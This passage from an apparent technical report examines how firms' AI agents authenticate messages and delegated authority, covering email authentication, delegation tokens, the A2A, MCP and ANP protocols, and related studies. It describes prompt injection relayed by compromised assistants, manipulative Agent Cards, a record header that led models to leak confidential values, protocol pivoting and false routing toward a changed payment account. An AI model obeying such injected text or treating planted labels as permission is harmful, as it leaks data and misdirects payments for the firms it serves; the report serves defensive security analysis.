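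DKIM adds a digital signature to a message. The sending server computes a hash of some or all of the message, which is a short value that changes if the content changes, and signs it with a private key. The receiver verifies the signature with the matching public key from the signer's DNS records. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) explains that the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message. A valid signature shows that the hashed content has not changed since the domain signed it. The signer need not be the author. A firm can let an outside company sign for its domain, so the supplier's signature might come from the vendor that runs its assistant.

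A message can pass SPF or DKIM for one domain and show a different one in the From address. The current version of the DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), therefore requires a pass from SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the From address. The owner of the From domain chooses whether the two domains must be identical or only belong to the same organization. The owner also publishes a preference for how receivers should treat mail that fails, but receivers may ignore it.

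Herr and Levine state that a pass shows only that the owner authorized the use of its domain, and implies nothing about the message's merit. They limit the standard to authenticating domains and exclude content analysis. The buyer can learn that an email came from the supplier, but not whether the finance manager, the invoice assistant or an intruder wrote it.

An assistant that searches old mail may not be able to verify it reliably. Kitterman recommends checking SPF during delivery because the sender's policy may change later, and Crocker and colleagues did not design DKIM for archives. If the buyer's assistant retrieves an email after six months, the supplier may have replaced the key that signed it. The buyer's software therefore needs to check each email on arrival and save the results with it.

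### Why a compromised assistant passes

Suppose an injected instruction makes the supplier's assistant copy that instruction into its next invoice query. The supplier's usual server sends the email and signs the hostile instruction along with everything else, so SPF, DKIM and DMARC all pass, as they do for mail from a hijacked account.

In this case, however, nobody has stolen a password or key, and the supplier's mail server is working correctly. The DKIM signature protects the hostile instruction from alteration on its way to the buyer.

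If the buyer's assistant copies the supplier's instruction into an email to the customer, it creates a new message, and the buyer's server signs it for the buyer's domain. The supplier's signature covers only the email that the supplier sent, so the customer can't use the new email's signature to trace the instruction to the supplier. The customer's checks correctly pass because the buyer did send the message.

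When a genuine email from the supplier is forwarded, it can fail checks that a hostile sentence copied by the buyer's assistant passes. If the buyer's server automatically forwards the supplier's email to the customer, SPF fails because the email arrives from a computer that is not on the supplier's list. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, call this a structural gap, since no sender can list every computer that might forward its mail. The DKIM signature can survive if the email is unchanged, but a new footer or a tag in the subject line may invalidate it.

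### ARC and the word of a forwarder

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an experimental attempt to fix this. Each participating server records the results of its own checks when a message arrives, then signs the record before sending the message on. The customer could see from the chain of records that the supplier's signature was valid before the buyer's server added a footer. ARC does not record what a server changed, and it provides no information about servers that did not participate.

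ARC ran into the problem that Christianson had set out in logic. A valid chain proves that the buyer's server reported a pass for the supplier's email, but the customer still has to decide whether to believe that report. To make that decision for all forwarded mail, receivers would have needed a reputation score for every forwarder on the internet. According to Adams and Levine, nobody managed to build such a system in ten years, and early adopters relied on lists of forwarders they already trusted. ARC worked best inside a single organization, where the same people ran all the servers.

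Adams and Levine call the main lesson "Signatures Are Not Trust" and recommend that firms stop using ARC between organizations. The charter in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* gives the responsible working group the sole task of retiring ARC, with a milestone in November 2026. Some of ARC's ideas may survive in DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM that would sign the source and destination of each message. That would make it harder to resend a signed email to somebody else, but it would not reveal that the supplier's assistant is compromised, because the assistant's email has a genuine source and goes to the intended recipient.

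### Content credentials and "written by AI"

Email signatures apply to a message, whereas content credentials apply to a file, such as a product sheet attached to a supplier's email. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains the standard for content credentials. The software that makes or edits a file writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which program made it, what edits followed, and whether a generative AI model produced any of it. The software adds a hash of the content and signs the manifest. Anyone can then check who signed the statements and whether the file has changed since. The signature does not prove that the statements or the file's contents are true, and a supplier can sign a product sheet that gives the wrong voltage for a motor.

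The manifest is usually embedded in the file, so it survives if the buyer attaches the unchanged product sheet to a new email. It is lost if the buyer's assistant summarizes the sheet or pastes a paragraph from it into an email, because the new text is not the file that the supplier's software hashed. Some programs also discard the manifest when they convert or save a file. A missing manifest is weak evidence of anything, because many legitimate documents never had one and an attacker can remove one.

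A valid credential might not have protected the employee in Måløy's Word example. If the website had signed the market analysis after the attacker altered it, she would have received a correctly signed file containing hidden instructions.

A label showing that AI wrote a message is even less useful for detecting attacks. When two firms' assistants correspond, nearly every legitimate message deserves the label, so blocking labelled mail would stop the firms' ordinary business. An intruder can also type an instruction by hand, which the supplier's assistant can then copy into an email. The label would be broadly accurate for that email, but it wouldn't show that the intruder wrote one of the paragraphs.

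*Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), by staff of JPMorgan Chase, Oracle and two other companies, proposes a way to describe such mixtures. It keeps one record of who delegated work to whom and another of what each stage produced and how it changed the content. A buyer could learn more from these records than from one label on the whole email, provided each stage describes its work correctly.

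The simple label still helps readers watch for the mistakes that language models make, such as the plausible but false email addresses in the Enron tests. Mail software could also use it to interrupt two assistants that are discussing a missing payment without anyone's knowledge. For example, the buyer could have its software pass a conversation to an employee after four machine-written messages in a row.

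### Records of who authorized an agent

The supplier's assistant can send an email that nobody at the supplier wanted. A delegation record is evidence of which person an agent is acting for, what that person authorized, and which agents passed the task along.

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) puts this evidence in a token, a small signed file that accompanies the task. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the first version. Suppose the supplier's finance manager asks her assistant to resolve some unmatched invoices. Her software issues a token containing her identity, her request in plain language, the sensitivity of the data involved and an expiry time, 24 hours later by default. The token can also list the tools the assistant may use and limit how many times agents may pass the task on. A signature, *s*₀, covers all these fields.

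Each agent that takes up the task adds a record with its identity, the time and a summary of what it means to do. The signature on the record for hop *n* is

*s*ₙ = Sign(*k*, [*s*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ₋₁, *h*ₙ]),

where *k* is a private key and the *h*s are the hop records, the earlier ones with their signatures attached. Because each signature covers everything before it, anyone who alters an earlier record invalidates that record's signature and all the later ones. A recipient can verify a chain of ten hops in under two milliseconds. It needs only the issuer's public key, the time and the identifier of the current session, so it doesn't have to contact a central service.

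Dalugoda states that "HDP does not prevent prompt injection at the semantic level". The protocol is meant to leave evidence, so if an injected instruction causes an action for which no valid token exists, an auditor can find the gap later. But an injected instruction can also mislead an assistant that does have a valid token. The assistant may then add a genuine record whose summary misrepresents its actions, and Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol alone cannot detect this. The buyer faces this case because its assistant already has permission to change orders and write to customers.

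The first version also uses the issuer's key for every signature, so a signature on a hop shows that the issuer recorded the hop but doesn't prove which agent produced it. This is a particular problem between firms, because the buyer's assistant could add a hop to the supplier's token only if the supplier signed the new record or shared its private key, and no sensible supplier would share the key. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version.

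In a competing design, Haberkamp (2026), in *Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)*, has each agent sign its own records. Every chain must begin with a person or a legally accountable organization. An agent that delegates part of its task issues a new token, and the new token can never carry more authority than the old one. If *P* is the parent token and *D* the one derived from it, then

scope(*D*) ⊆ scope(*P*), expiry(*D*) ≤ expiry(*P*), depth(*D*) = depth(*P*) − 1.

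A token's depth is the number of further delegations it allows. When an agent delegates, the new token must keep every prohibition in the old one. An agent must refuse any instruction outside its token's scope, even from the agent that issued the token. If the finance manager authorizes credit notes of up to $5,000, no assistant later in the chain can obtain a valid token for $50,000, but a compromised assistant could still issue a false credit note for $4,900.

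IPP specifies how agents from two firms interact. A supplier's agent presents its token to a buyer's agent, which traces the signatures back to the person or organization that authorized the task and checks that the token is current and covers the request. The buyer's agent may then respond, and both agents record the exchange. A successful check shows that the supplier's manager authorized the request, but she may have no right to change the buyer's order records. The buyer has to decide that under its own rules.

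The two protocols differ most in how a firm cancels an authorization. IPP uses a registry of cancelled tokens, which agents should normally check every five seconds and again just before making a payment or sending an outside message. Cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it. If an agent cannot reach the registry, it must stop work unless its token allows a grace period. HDP relies on expiry instead of a registry, so a token stolen in the morning might remain usable in the same session until the next day. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive work.

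IPP also requires every token to include a seal linking it to a key that Haberkamp generated, and software must reject tokens without the seal. Large firms may hesitate to build their authorizations around one person's project. HDP has no such seal. Both protocols are individual submissions to the IETF, which has adopted neither as a standard.

Few agents signed their requests in 2025, even though signing is a much smaller step than carrying a complete delegation record. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 surveyed systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. That count is a year old, and vendors have released many agents since.

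### Labels that the next firm can ignore

A data label is an instruction about how to treat a text. It may mark the text as untrusted, so that an assistant does not obey commands in it, or show whether the reader may share it. Defences such as RTW-A track untrusted text inside one firm, where the same administrators control both the software that applies labels and the software that reads them.

Separate firms lack that common control. Suppose the buyer's software marks a sentence from the supplier as untrusted, and the buyer's assistant repeats the sentence to the customer. The label works only if the email includes it and the customer's software recognizes and enforces it. Otherwise the sentence looks like the buyer's own. The customer can protect itself by treating all incoming text as untrusted, but it has no equally convenient fallback for confidentiality. If it treated everything from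 the buyer as secret, it could not tell the installation contractor the delivery date.

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, August 2026) is a controlled study of how sharing labels affected what agents sent. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects a language model to tools and stored data, and A2A, which lets one agent pass work to another. Firms might well combine the two. In each trial, the software fetched a fictional record through MCP, and the model then chose either to send a message to an outside agent through A2A or to stop.

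There were ten records, including one for a procurement vendor. Each appeared with a header marking it as confidential, with no header, and with the header "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE". The values in the record stayed the same. Four models saw each version four times, for a total of

10 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 480 trials.

The models' standing policy forbade them to send confidential, internal or sensitive content without explicit authorization. Mahapatra counted a disclosure if the outgoing message contained at least one of six values verbatim, such as a name, an account number or an internal note.

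Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a value in 5 of 40 trials with no header and in 37 of 40 with the public header. The count rose from 0 to 10 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 0 to 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra disclosed nothing under any header. The header mainly changed whether Claude sent a message, since every message it sent contained at least one of the values. Luna sent a message in at least 36 of 40 trials whatever the header, but included the values only when the record was marked public.

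The confidential header had no measurable benefit, but this does not show that such labels are useless. The three GPT models disclosed nothing from unlabelled records, so the header could not reduce their disclosures. Claude disclosed a value in one trial with the header and five without it, too few disclosures to establish a difference.

Mahapatra describes an association in one configuration and makes no general causal claim. Because the records were closely matched, the header is the most likely explanation within this test, but other policies or tasks could produce different rates. The public header also combined two phrases that the study did not test separately. Exact text matching would have missed a paraphrased disclosure. An earlier experiment with only the confidential and public headers found the same 90-percentage-point difference for Claude and smaller differences in the same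 direction for Luna and Sol.

The outgoing messages almost never included the header. At most one message in each group of 40 trials repeated it, so at least 36 of Claude's 37 disclosures under the public header reached the outside agent without the header. Losing a label that permits sharing does little harm, but if an assistant dropped a restriction in the same way, the next firm would receive the data with no indication that the data should stay private.

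The result also shows why a firm should be careful about who can apply a label. Anyone who can write to a record can add a sentence declaring it public, and some models will treat that as permission. The buyer's software should set the label from the buyer's own rules and check it outside the model before a message leaves. HDP includes a data classification in its signed token, which protects the label from later changes, but the firm's other software must enforce it.

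Mahapatra also tested false claims of authority. In the earlier study, an outside agent claimed that somebody had already approved an action and urged the model to carry it out. No model requested a tool that would change anything in any of the 319 usable trials, which included trials with harmless comparison messages. Mahapatra does not count this as resistance, because the task may have given the models too little reason to act on either kind of message.

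| Signal | What it proves | What it leaves open | What a compromised sender can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain's owner authorized the sending computer | Who wrote the message | Send hostile text through the firm's usual server |
| DKIM | The signed content has not changed since the domain signed it | Whether the content is true or safe | Get a valid signature on hostile text |
| DMARC | The owner authorized the use of its domain in the From address | Which person or assistant sent the message | Write from the firm's real address |
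| ARC | Participating servers reported certain earlier results | Whether those servers are reliable, and what they changed | Report false results when forwarding mail |
| Content credential | A signer made certain statements about this exact file | Whether the statements are true | Sign a file that contains hidden instructions |
| AI-authorship label | Somebody declared that AI wrote the text; a signature can show who | Whether the text is accurate or safe | Leave the label off, or put an accurate one on hostile text |
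| Delegation record | The holder of a key authorized a task within stated limits | Whether an action matches what that person wanted | Misuse the authority within those limits |
| Data label | Somebody applied the label; a signature can show who | Whether the next firm keeps and enforces it | Apply a false label |

### What provenance is worth after an incident

The best case for provenance is that it helps trace an injection, even one it did not stop. Suppose the customer discovers on Thursday that the buyer gave it a false delivery date. The email's DKIM result shows that the message went through the buyer's mail system, so the customer need not look for an impostor. The buyer checks which stored messages its assistant used and finds the supplier's email, with its own saved DKIM result. The supplier's delegation record then identifies the assistant and the task, or shows that nobody authorized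 the message.

Good records also allow a narrower response. The supplier can cancel the affected assistant's token, and under IPP this also cancels the tokens derived from it. The buyer can refuse requests from that assistant and still accept orders and invoices from the supplier's staff. If the buyer knew only that something harmful came from the supplier's domain, it might have to block the whole firm and delay its own production.

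The same evidence could help decide who pays in a dispute like *Beau Townsend*. A signed history could show which firm's assistant introduced a false bank account and whether an employee authorized the change. Firms that expect such a history to identify them also have more reason to secure their assistants.

Authentication also helps with prevention, because rules about authority depend on it. The buyer may decide that only the supplier can withdraw its own invoices, but it can't apply that rule to a sender it can't identify. With DMARC, a criminal who wants to use the supplier's exact address has to compromise the supplier or its mail service, which is harder than typing the address into a forged message.

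These benefits require firms to keep and share the records, which creates problems. Dalugoda warns that tokens may count as personal data under European privacy law, and Haberkamp notes that they contain sensitive information about a firm's operations. A supplier might reasonably object to giving every customer a signed account of what its finance manager asked for. Cancelling a token does not remove the hostile text. The customer still has to find and delete every copy of the buyer's email in its search index, and correct whatever its assistant has already sent to others.

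## How agent-to-agent protocols check identity and authority

When two assistants correspond by email, each must work out from ordinary text who is asking for what. An agent-to-agent protocol is a shared standard by which agents find each other, identify themselves, and exchange tasks and results. The main example is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and transferred to the Linux Foundation that June. With A2A, the buyer can check which client is calling before its assistant reads the message, but the buyer still has to decide what that client may do.

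### One exchange, from card to result

Version 1.0 of A2A dates from March 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options, and the example here does the same. Suppose the supplier's assistant uses A2A to ask the buyer about the mismatched invoice. It starts the exchange, so it is the client, and the buyer's assistant is the server.

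1. The buyer must make an Agent Card available. This is the file in which an A2A agent states its identity, skills, address and security requirements. The supplier's assistant can fetch the card from a standard location on the buyer's website, find it in a catalogue, or use a copy that an employee entered by hand.
2. The buyer may sign the card. Its software first puts the contents into a standard form, so that a stray space or a different order cannot change the result, and then signs that form. The supplier's assistant should verify a signature before it trusts the card.
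3. The supplier's assistant learns from the card which kinds of credential the buyer accepts. The supplier obtains a credential through a separate process, and its assistant includes it in every request. The buyer's server must authenticate each request against the requirements it has declared. In production, the connection must use encryption.
4. The supplier's assistant sends a message containing text, files or structured data, and the buyer's server must validate the input.
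5. The buyer's assistant may reply at once or open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed". The server must check that a client has access to a task before showing or cancelling it.
6. The buyer's assistant should return its result as an artifact, A2A's term for an output such as a document or a set of data.

The signature on the card mainly protects the supplier, whose assistant might otherwise send invoice details to an impostor. According to AG2's *card signing* documentation, the signature remains valid after the card passes through a cache or a registry, whereas encryption authenticates only a connection. The buyer's risk is a hostile instruction in the supplier's message, and the buyer relies on the supplier's credential to guard against it. But a compromised assistant at the supplier still has a valid credential, just as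 its email still gets a valid DKIM signature.

A2A added the agent card's signature field in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to create and check signatures. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) warns that a valid signature protects the card's contents, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key with the work.

| Step | Required | Recommended or optional | Left to the firms |
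|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the card | The server provides one | Several ways to find it | Which catalogue to use |
| Card signature | A fixed method, if anyone signs | Signing is optional; verifying is recommended | Whose keys to trust |
| Authentication | Encryption, and a check of every request | The client should check the server's certificate | Which credentials to accept and how to issue them |
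| Message | Validation of the input | Limits on size and complexity | What the text asks for, and whether to do it |
| Task | A check on the client's access | Pausing to request authorization | The rules behind the check |
| Result | | Returning it as an artifact | Whether to believe it |

### A request that does not name an action

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that an Agent Card can list skills and the permissions each one needs, but a request has no field that names the skill or operation the client wants. The server has to infer it from the message. Suppose the buyer wants to let suppliers ask about invoices but not move delivery dates. A fixed rule applied when the message arrives has no field to check against that policy, and if a language model classifies the request, the message's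 text can influence the classification.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the operation in a separate field. The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions, so a dishonest client would gain nothing by declaring an operation it isn't allowed to perform. If the supplier's assistant declared an invoice query but its message asked for a new delivery date, the buyer's software would reject the request or stop to ask for approval. Nobody has registered such an extension, and AGNTCY presents it only as an illustration.

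A2A also gives each message one of two roles, "user" or "agent", and the client's messages have the "user" role. If a supplier's assistant is the client and the buyer's software passes that label on to its own model, the supplier's text looks to the model like a request from the buyer's staff. Zha and Wang found the same risk with saved notes.

A2A has a standard way for an agent to ask for missing authority. Suppose the buyer's assistant needs access to the supplier's invoicing system to settle the query. It can pause the task and ask the supplier's assistant to arrange the authorization. If the supplier's assistant is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request to that agent, and so on until the request reaches a person. The credential should then go directly to the agent that needs it, because if it were sent through the chain, every agent along the way could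 read it.

This works when the client's side owns whatever needs approval. A buyer should not ask a supplier to approve a change to the buyer's own order records, so the buyer's software would have to contact one of the buyer's employees instead, which A2A permits.

Under a draft addition to the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, an agent must not treat the pause itself as authorization or assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same task. A2A lets the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension define what the approval covers, how long it lasts and how it is cancelled.

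### MCP, ANP and the meaning of an identity

MCP connects an agent to tools rather than to other agents, so the buyer's assistant might receive the supplier's request through A2A and then use MCP to reach the order database. Each MCP request to use a tool includes the tool's name, so the buyer can write a rule that blocks any call to the tool that changes delivery dates, and applying the rule doesn't require interpreting a sentence. AGNTCY's own software applies such rules when each call is made and can hold a call until an employee approves it.

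Both protocols can use OAuth, a common standard for granting software limited access to an account. Between firms, OAuth usually requires somebody to register each client in advance and exchange a secret. If the buyer had 40 suppliers with three agents each, it would have to maintain 120 registrations. A draft standard at the IETF would let a client use a web address as its identifier. The server would fetch the client's details and public keys from that address, so the client's identity would depend on control of a domain. MCP's July 28, 2026 revision recommends this method for clients that are not already registered.

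The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) uses decentralized identifiers. The holder of an identifier proves control of it with a cryptographic key instead of an account at a central authority. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this lets agents on different platforms authenticate each other and communicate with end-to-end encryption. Such an identifier can show a buyer that it is dealing with the same agent as last month, but the buyer needs further evidence to connect that agent to the company that signed the supply contract.

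| Protocol | Connects | Evidence of identity | Treatment of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An agent to tools and data | Often an OAuth credential | The request names a tool, so a firm can write a rule for it |
| A2A | One agent to another | A credential with each request; an Agent Card, sometimes signed | The server must check access, but each firm writes the rules |
| ANP | Agents on different networks | A decentralized identifier and its key | A verified identifier does not settle what its holder may do |

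Anbiaee and colleagues, of the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compared these three with Agora, a protocol that lets agents negotiate their own message formats. They identified twelve protocol-level risks and used expert judgement to rate the likelihood and impact of each while a system is being set up, operated and updated. They also noted that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and has no explicit model of an attacker.

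Their one measured case concerns MCP, where an agent connected to several servers can run a tool from the wrong provider because the protocol does not require validation of the link between a tool and its provider's identity. For instance, the buyer's assistant might have two services that both offer a shipment lookup, and call the one with no information about this shipment. The obvious remedy is to make that validation mandatory. Checking only the tool's name would not catch the mistake.

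### Eleven weaknesses in a fully compliant exchange

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed A2A on the assumption that every party follows every requirement and recommendation and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Any weakness that remains under those conditions is a gap in the design rather than the result of careless programming.

The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 short statements, and then into a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 moves between them. They searched the map for paths that break one of the specification's own security goals without breaking any of its rules. Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automated review discarded one. Three of the researchers then went through the other 16 by hand and discarded a duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented. The remaining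 eleven give a precision of

11 / 15 ≈ 73.3%.

The map seems to have been essential, because a language model working from the specification alone proposed nine weaknesses and none of them passed the same review.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision, *P*, with recall, *R*, the share of real weaknesses found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A precision of 73.3% and an F1 of 84.6% imply a recall of 100%. But there is no independent list of A2A's weaknesses to measure recall against, so this figure does not mean that the researchers found all of them.

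| Class of weakness | Findings | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | Nobody vouches for an agent's stated skills; a card can name the source of the key that verifies it | A client trusts the wrong agent with confidential data |
| No owner | A conversation's identifier does not belong to a particular client | One client's information affects or appears in another's answers |
| Lost identity and growing authority | The original requester's identity disappears after a hop; authorization can exceed its intended scope | An agent in the middle misuses credentials |
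| Weak control during a task | Updates can outlast a client's access; results can arrive in unprotected pieces; two requests can conflict; notification addresses lack verification | Data leaks or changes |
| Stalled work | Agents can delegate in a circle; paused tasks have no time limit | A task never finishes |

The problem closest to transitive trust is the loss of identity, which occurs because each A2A agent authenticates only its immediate caller. Suppose the customer's assistant gives the buyer's assistant a task, and the buyer's assistant passes part of it to the supplier. A request for authorization from the supplier can then travel back through the buyer to an employee at the customer. The request appears to come from the buyer, and A2A gives her no way to tell which firm will use the access, so she may be relying on a company she has never heard of.

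Lotfi and colleagues propose carrying the requester's identity and the chain of agents in a signed token, similar to the delegation records in HDP and IPP. They would also tie each credential to the agent that needs it, so that an intermediate agent could not reuse it. A firm cannot make this change alone, because the chain loses the information at the first agent that doesn't pass it on.

The researchers propose binding each conversation to the client that created it and rejecting other clients unless the owner has shared the conversation. The A2A specification already requires servers to limit access to "tasks and other resources", which might include conversations, but the researchers read the detailed requirements as covering only tasks. Developers will probably disagree about what the wording covers, which is a good reason to clarify it.

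One proposal is for an independent party to sign a statement vouching for an agent's skills. The client would need to get that party's key from a source it already trusts, and it still could not be sure how the agent would behave on a particular job.

The researchers checked three findings with formal models. In each, the weakness appeared under A2A's existing protections and disappeared once they added the proposed protection. They did not test deployed agents, and a careful developer may already have closed some of these gaps. They reported the two most serious findings, the unowned conversations and the lost identity, to A2A's maintainers. The project's steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

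### What 310 Agent Cards contained

An Agent Card can also be an attack, because a client's model reads the card's descriptions to choose an agent, and those descriptions can contain an instruction, just as an email can. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for cards on 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones.

Two people labelled the cards independently, agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent, and its description included an instruction for other agents to recommend that agent above its competitors. The labels are based only on the cards' text, so an agent with a card labelled benign could still misuse whatever a client sends it.

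Because they had so few bad cards to study, the researchers also made 600 of their own by inserting each of ten kinds of manipulation into 60 benign cards. These manipulations influence the choice of agent, misrepresent its abilities or hide something from inspection. Their proposed defence, SecCard, checks a card's format, applies fixed rules for signs such as disguised characters, and asks a separate language model to judge the meaning. That model has no tools or memory, so a card that deceives it can only cause a wrong judgment.

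The results depended heavily on the model. These four of the nine they tested show the range:

| Judging model | Suspicious or malicious public cards caught, of 28 | Benign public cards flagged, of 282 | Inserted attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 33.7% |

GPT-5.5 flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards, a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but its rate was about 5% on the larger public sample. Claude Haiku caught every untrustworthy public card but also flagged nearly half of the benign ones. A firm that used Claude Haiku would either reject many legitimate partners or have employees review many harmless cards.

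Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured whether SecCard recognized manipulated cards, but not how often such cards deceive a working assistant, so we cannot tell from their study how much harm the defence would prevent. They recommend checking a card before a model uses it to choose an agent, even if the card has a valid signature.

A stranger's card poses less risk to the buyer and the supplier because they already know each other. An employee can enter the partner's address by hand, so the assistant never has to choose among advertisements. An intruder at the buyer could still alter the buyer's real card, and the altered card would pass the signature check if the intruder could also use the buyer's signing key.

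### Protocol pivoting

A pivot is a move from one compromised position to another. In protocol pivoting, a request enters through one protocol and is trusted more in the next because a familiar agent is now sending it.

Suppose a supplier's email asks for a change that the supplier has no right to make. The buyer's mail assistant passes the request through A2A to the buyer's order assistant, which uses MCP to update the database. The order assistant receives a valid credential from the mail assistant, and the database service receives one from the order assistant. Both checks correctly identify the immediate caller, but neither shows that the request began in an outsider's email. This is the confused deputy problem extended across several programs.

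The concern is plausible, but the evidence is still indirect. Zha and Wang tested a weak agent directing a stronger one, and Mahapatra's trials found that labels were lost between MCP and A2A, but each result covers only part of the path. Anbiaee and colleagues include risks from combining protocols in their analysis, while Lotfi and colleagues leave combining A2A and MCP to future work. None of these studies measured how often a request gains authority in this way between firms.

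Two IETF drafts address parts of the problem. One would have requests within a single organization's systems carry an unchangeable record of the chain of calls, which could help the buyer's order assistant recognize a request that began outside. The other covers the exchange of authorization information between organizations. Until such standards exist, the buyer's own software has to record where each request came from.

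### Who should define authority

The A2A specification leaves authorization to the firm that runs the agent. It treats agents as ordinary business applications, which already have identity systems and access rules. This is sensible for most decisions, because permissions depend on the contract and on the buyer's internal rules. For example, a supplier may be allowed to withdraw its own invoice but not to move a delivery date. A universal rule would either forbid legitimate business or permit too much.

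Critics reply that firms often leave optional protections off. OpenClaw's unused security controls and the rarity of signed agent requests in 2025 support this. Software can also make a safeguard easy to omit. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documentation describes a trimmed version of the card with five fields, none for signatures. That documentation covers only one programming interface, so the published cards may still include signatures. The study of 310 cards does not report how many were signed.

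Lotfi and colleagues' objection is stronger because the eleven weaknesses they describe remain even when firms use every optional safeguard. The buyer can write its own rules about delivery dates, but it cannot recover the identity of a firm further up the chain if the protocol never transmitted it. It therefore seems right to let each firm decide which actions to permit, and to standardize the information that firms must pass to one another.

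Making a check mandatory does not guarantee that people will implement it properly. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organizations that published an Agent Card, but a client following the standard could read the cards of only ten. Version 1.0 changed the card's format, so some of the others may have been using an older version. Either way, a new security requirement would reach many firms slowly unless the software they install enforced it by default.

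These public cards don't fully measure adoption because partners can exchange cards privately. Lumar's *A2A agent card* page lists more than 150 supporting organizations and says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer A2A in their agent platforms, but an organization can support a standard without using it to trade. Microsoft (2026) had updated its Agent Framework to version 1 by late April, while the official JavaScript software reached that version on July 22, four months after the specification. If the steering committee accepts the proposed fixes, firms can expect a similar wait before both ends of an exchange support them.

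## How far a compromise travels and what makes a chain grow or die out

A hostile message can spoil the task its reader is working on, turn the reader into a source of more hostile messages, or both. The buyer's assistant might pay the wrong account because of one message but never pass it on. Or it might copy an instruction to every customer while its own records stay correct. Researchers have mostly measured the two effects in separate studies, and a firm needs both kinds of result to judge its exposure.

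### A payment rule applied to a false record

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) follows false messages through tasks that several agents carry out together. The attacker is a legitimate participant with a valid identity and ordinary privileges. It steals no passwords and controls only what its role allows it to publish or send. A supplier whose assistant has gone wrong is in much the same position.

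The researchers' rule is that an agent may use a message for an action only if the message is valid under the protocol and the task allows that use:

Authorized(*x*, *a*) = Valid(*x*) ∧ Allowed(*x*, *a*).

Here *x* is the message, *a* is the action, and ∧ means "and". Signatures and credentials are evidence of validity. Whether the task allows the use depends on the sender's role and on what the firm has delegated to it.

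One of the test cases closely resembles business email compromise. A vendor has asked for payment into a different bank account. A coordinating agent must find the service that keeps the vendor's records, and a payment agent may change the account only if the record shows a completed call-back and an authorization. In the harmless version, the coordinator queries the right service, which reports that the call-back is still pending, so the payment agent keeps the old account. In the malicious version, an unrelated supplier service advertises that it handles account changes. The coordinator picks that service, which reports the change as verified and authorized, and the payment agent prepares to use the new account.

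The payment agent applied its rule correctly both times, but nobody had checked whether the service had any authority over that vendor's record. A firm that requires a call-back also needs to control who can report that the call took place.

The full test has 975 matched pairs of malicious and benign tasks across healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The pairs are split evenly among three protocols, A2A, ANP and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), with 325 pairs each. BCS is a system from the Chinese company Ant Group in which a central service routes messages between registered agents. The two tasks in a pair differ only in the attacker's contribution. Liu and colleagues ran every pair with three models, for a total of 5,850 runs.

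### How often an accepted attack did harm

An attack succeeds locally if it achieves its immediate aim, such as getting the coordinator to choose the wrong service. Consequence conversion is the share of locally successful attacks that go on to change the outcome of the task. Local success rates were often 90% or higher, while conversion ranged from 7.1% to 100%. The table shows two kinds of attack for which the local success rate alone can be misleading. Its last column is the product of the two rates, and the ANP figure is approximate because both of its rates are averages.

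| Attack | Model | Local success | Consequence conversion | Tasks harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content messages in ANP | MiniMax-M3 | 92.0% | 19.4% | about 18% |
| Content messages in ANP | GLM-5.2 | 97.3% | 7.1% | about 7% |
| Content messages in ANP | GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 12.6% | about 11% |
| Routing changes in BCS | MiniMax-M3 | 66.7% | 100% | 67% |
| Routing changes in BCS | GLM-5.2 | 66.7% | 100% | 67% |
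| Routing changes in BCS | GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3% | 100% | 48% |

The BCS routing changes did several times as much harm as the ANP messages, but a firm that looked only at local success would protect itself against the ANP messages first. Agents that received a false claim through ANP often asked for evidence, checked the claim against the task, or chose another source. A routing change alters which agent receives the work next, and in BCS no later agent corrected the change.

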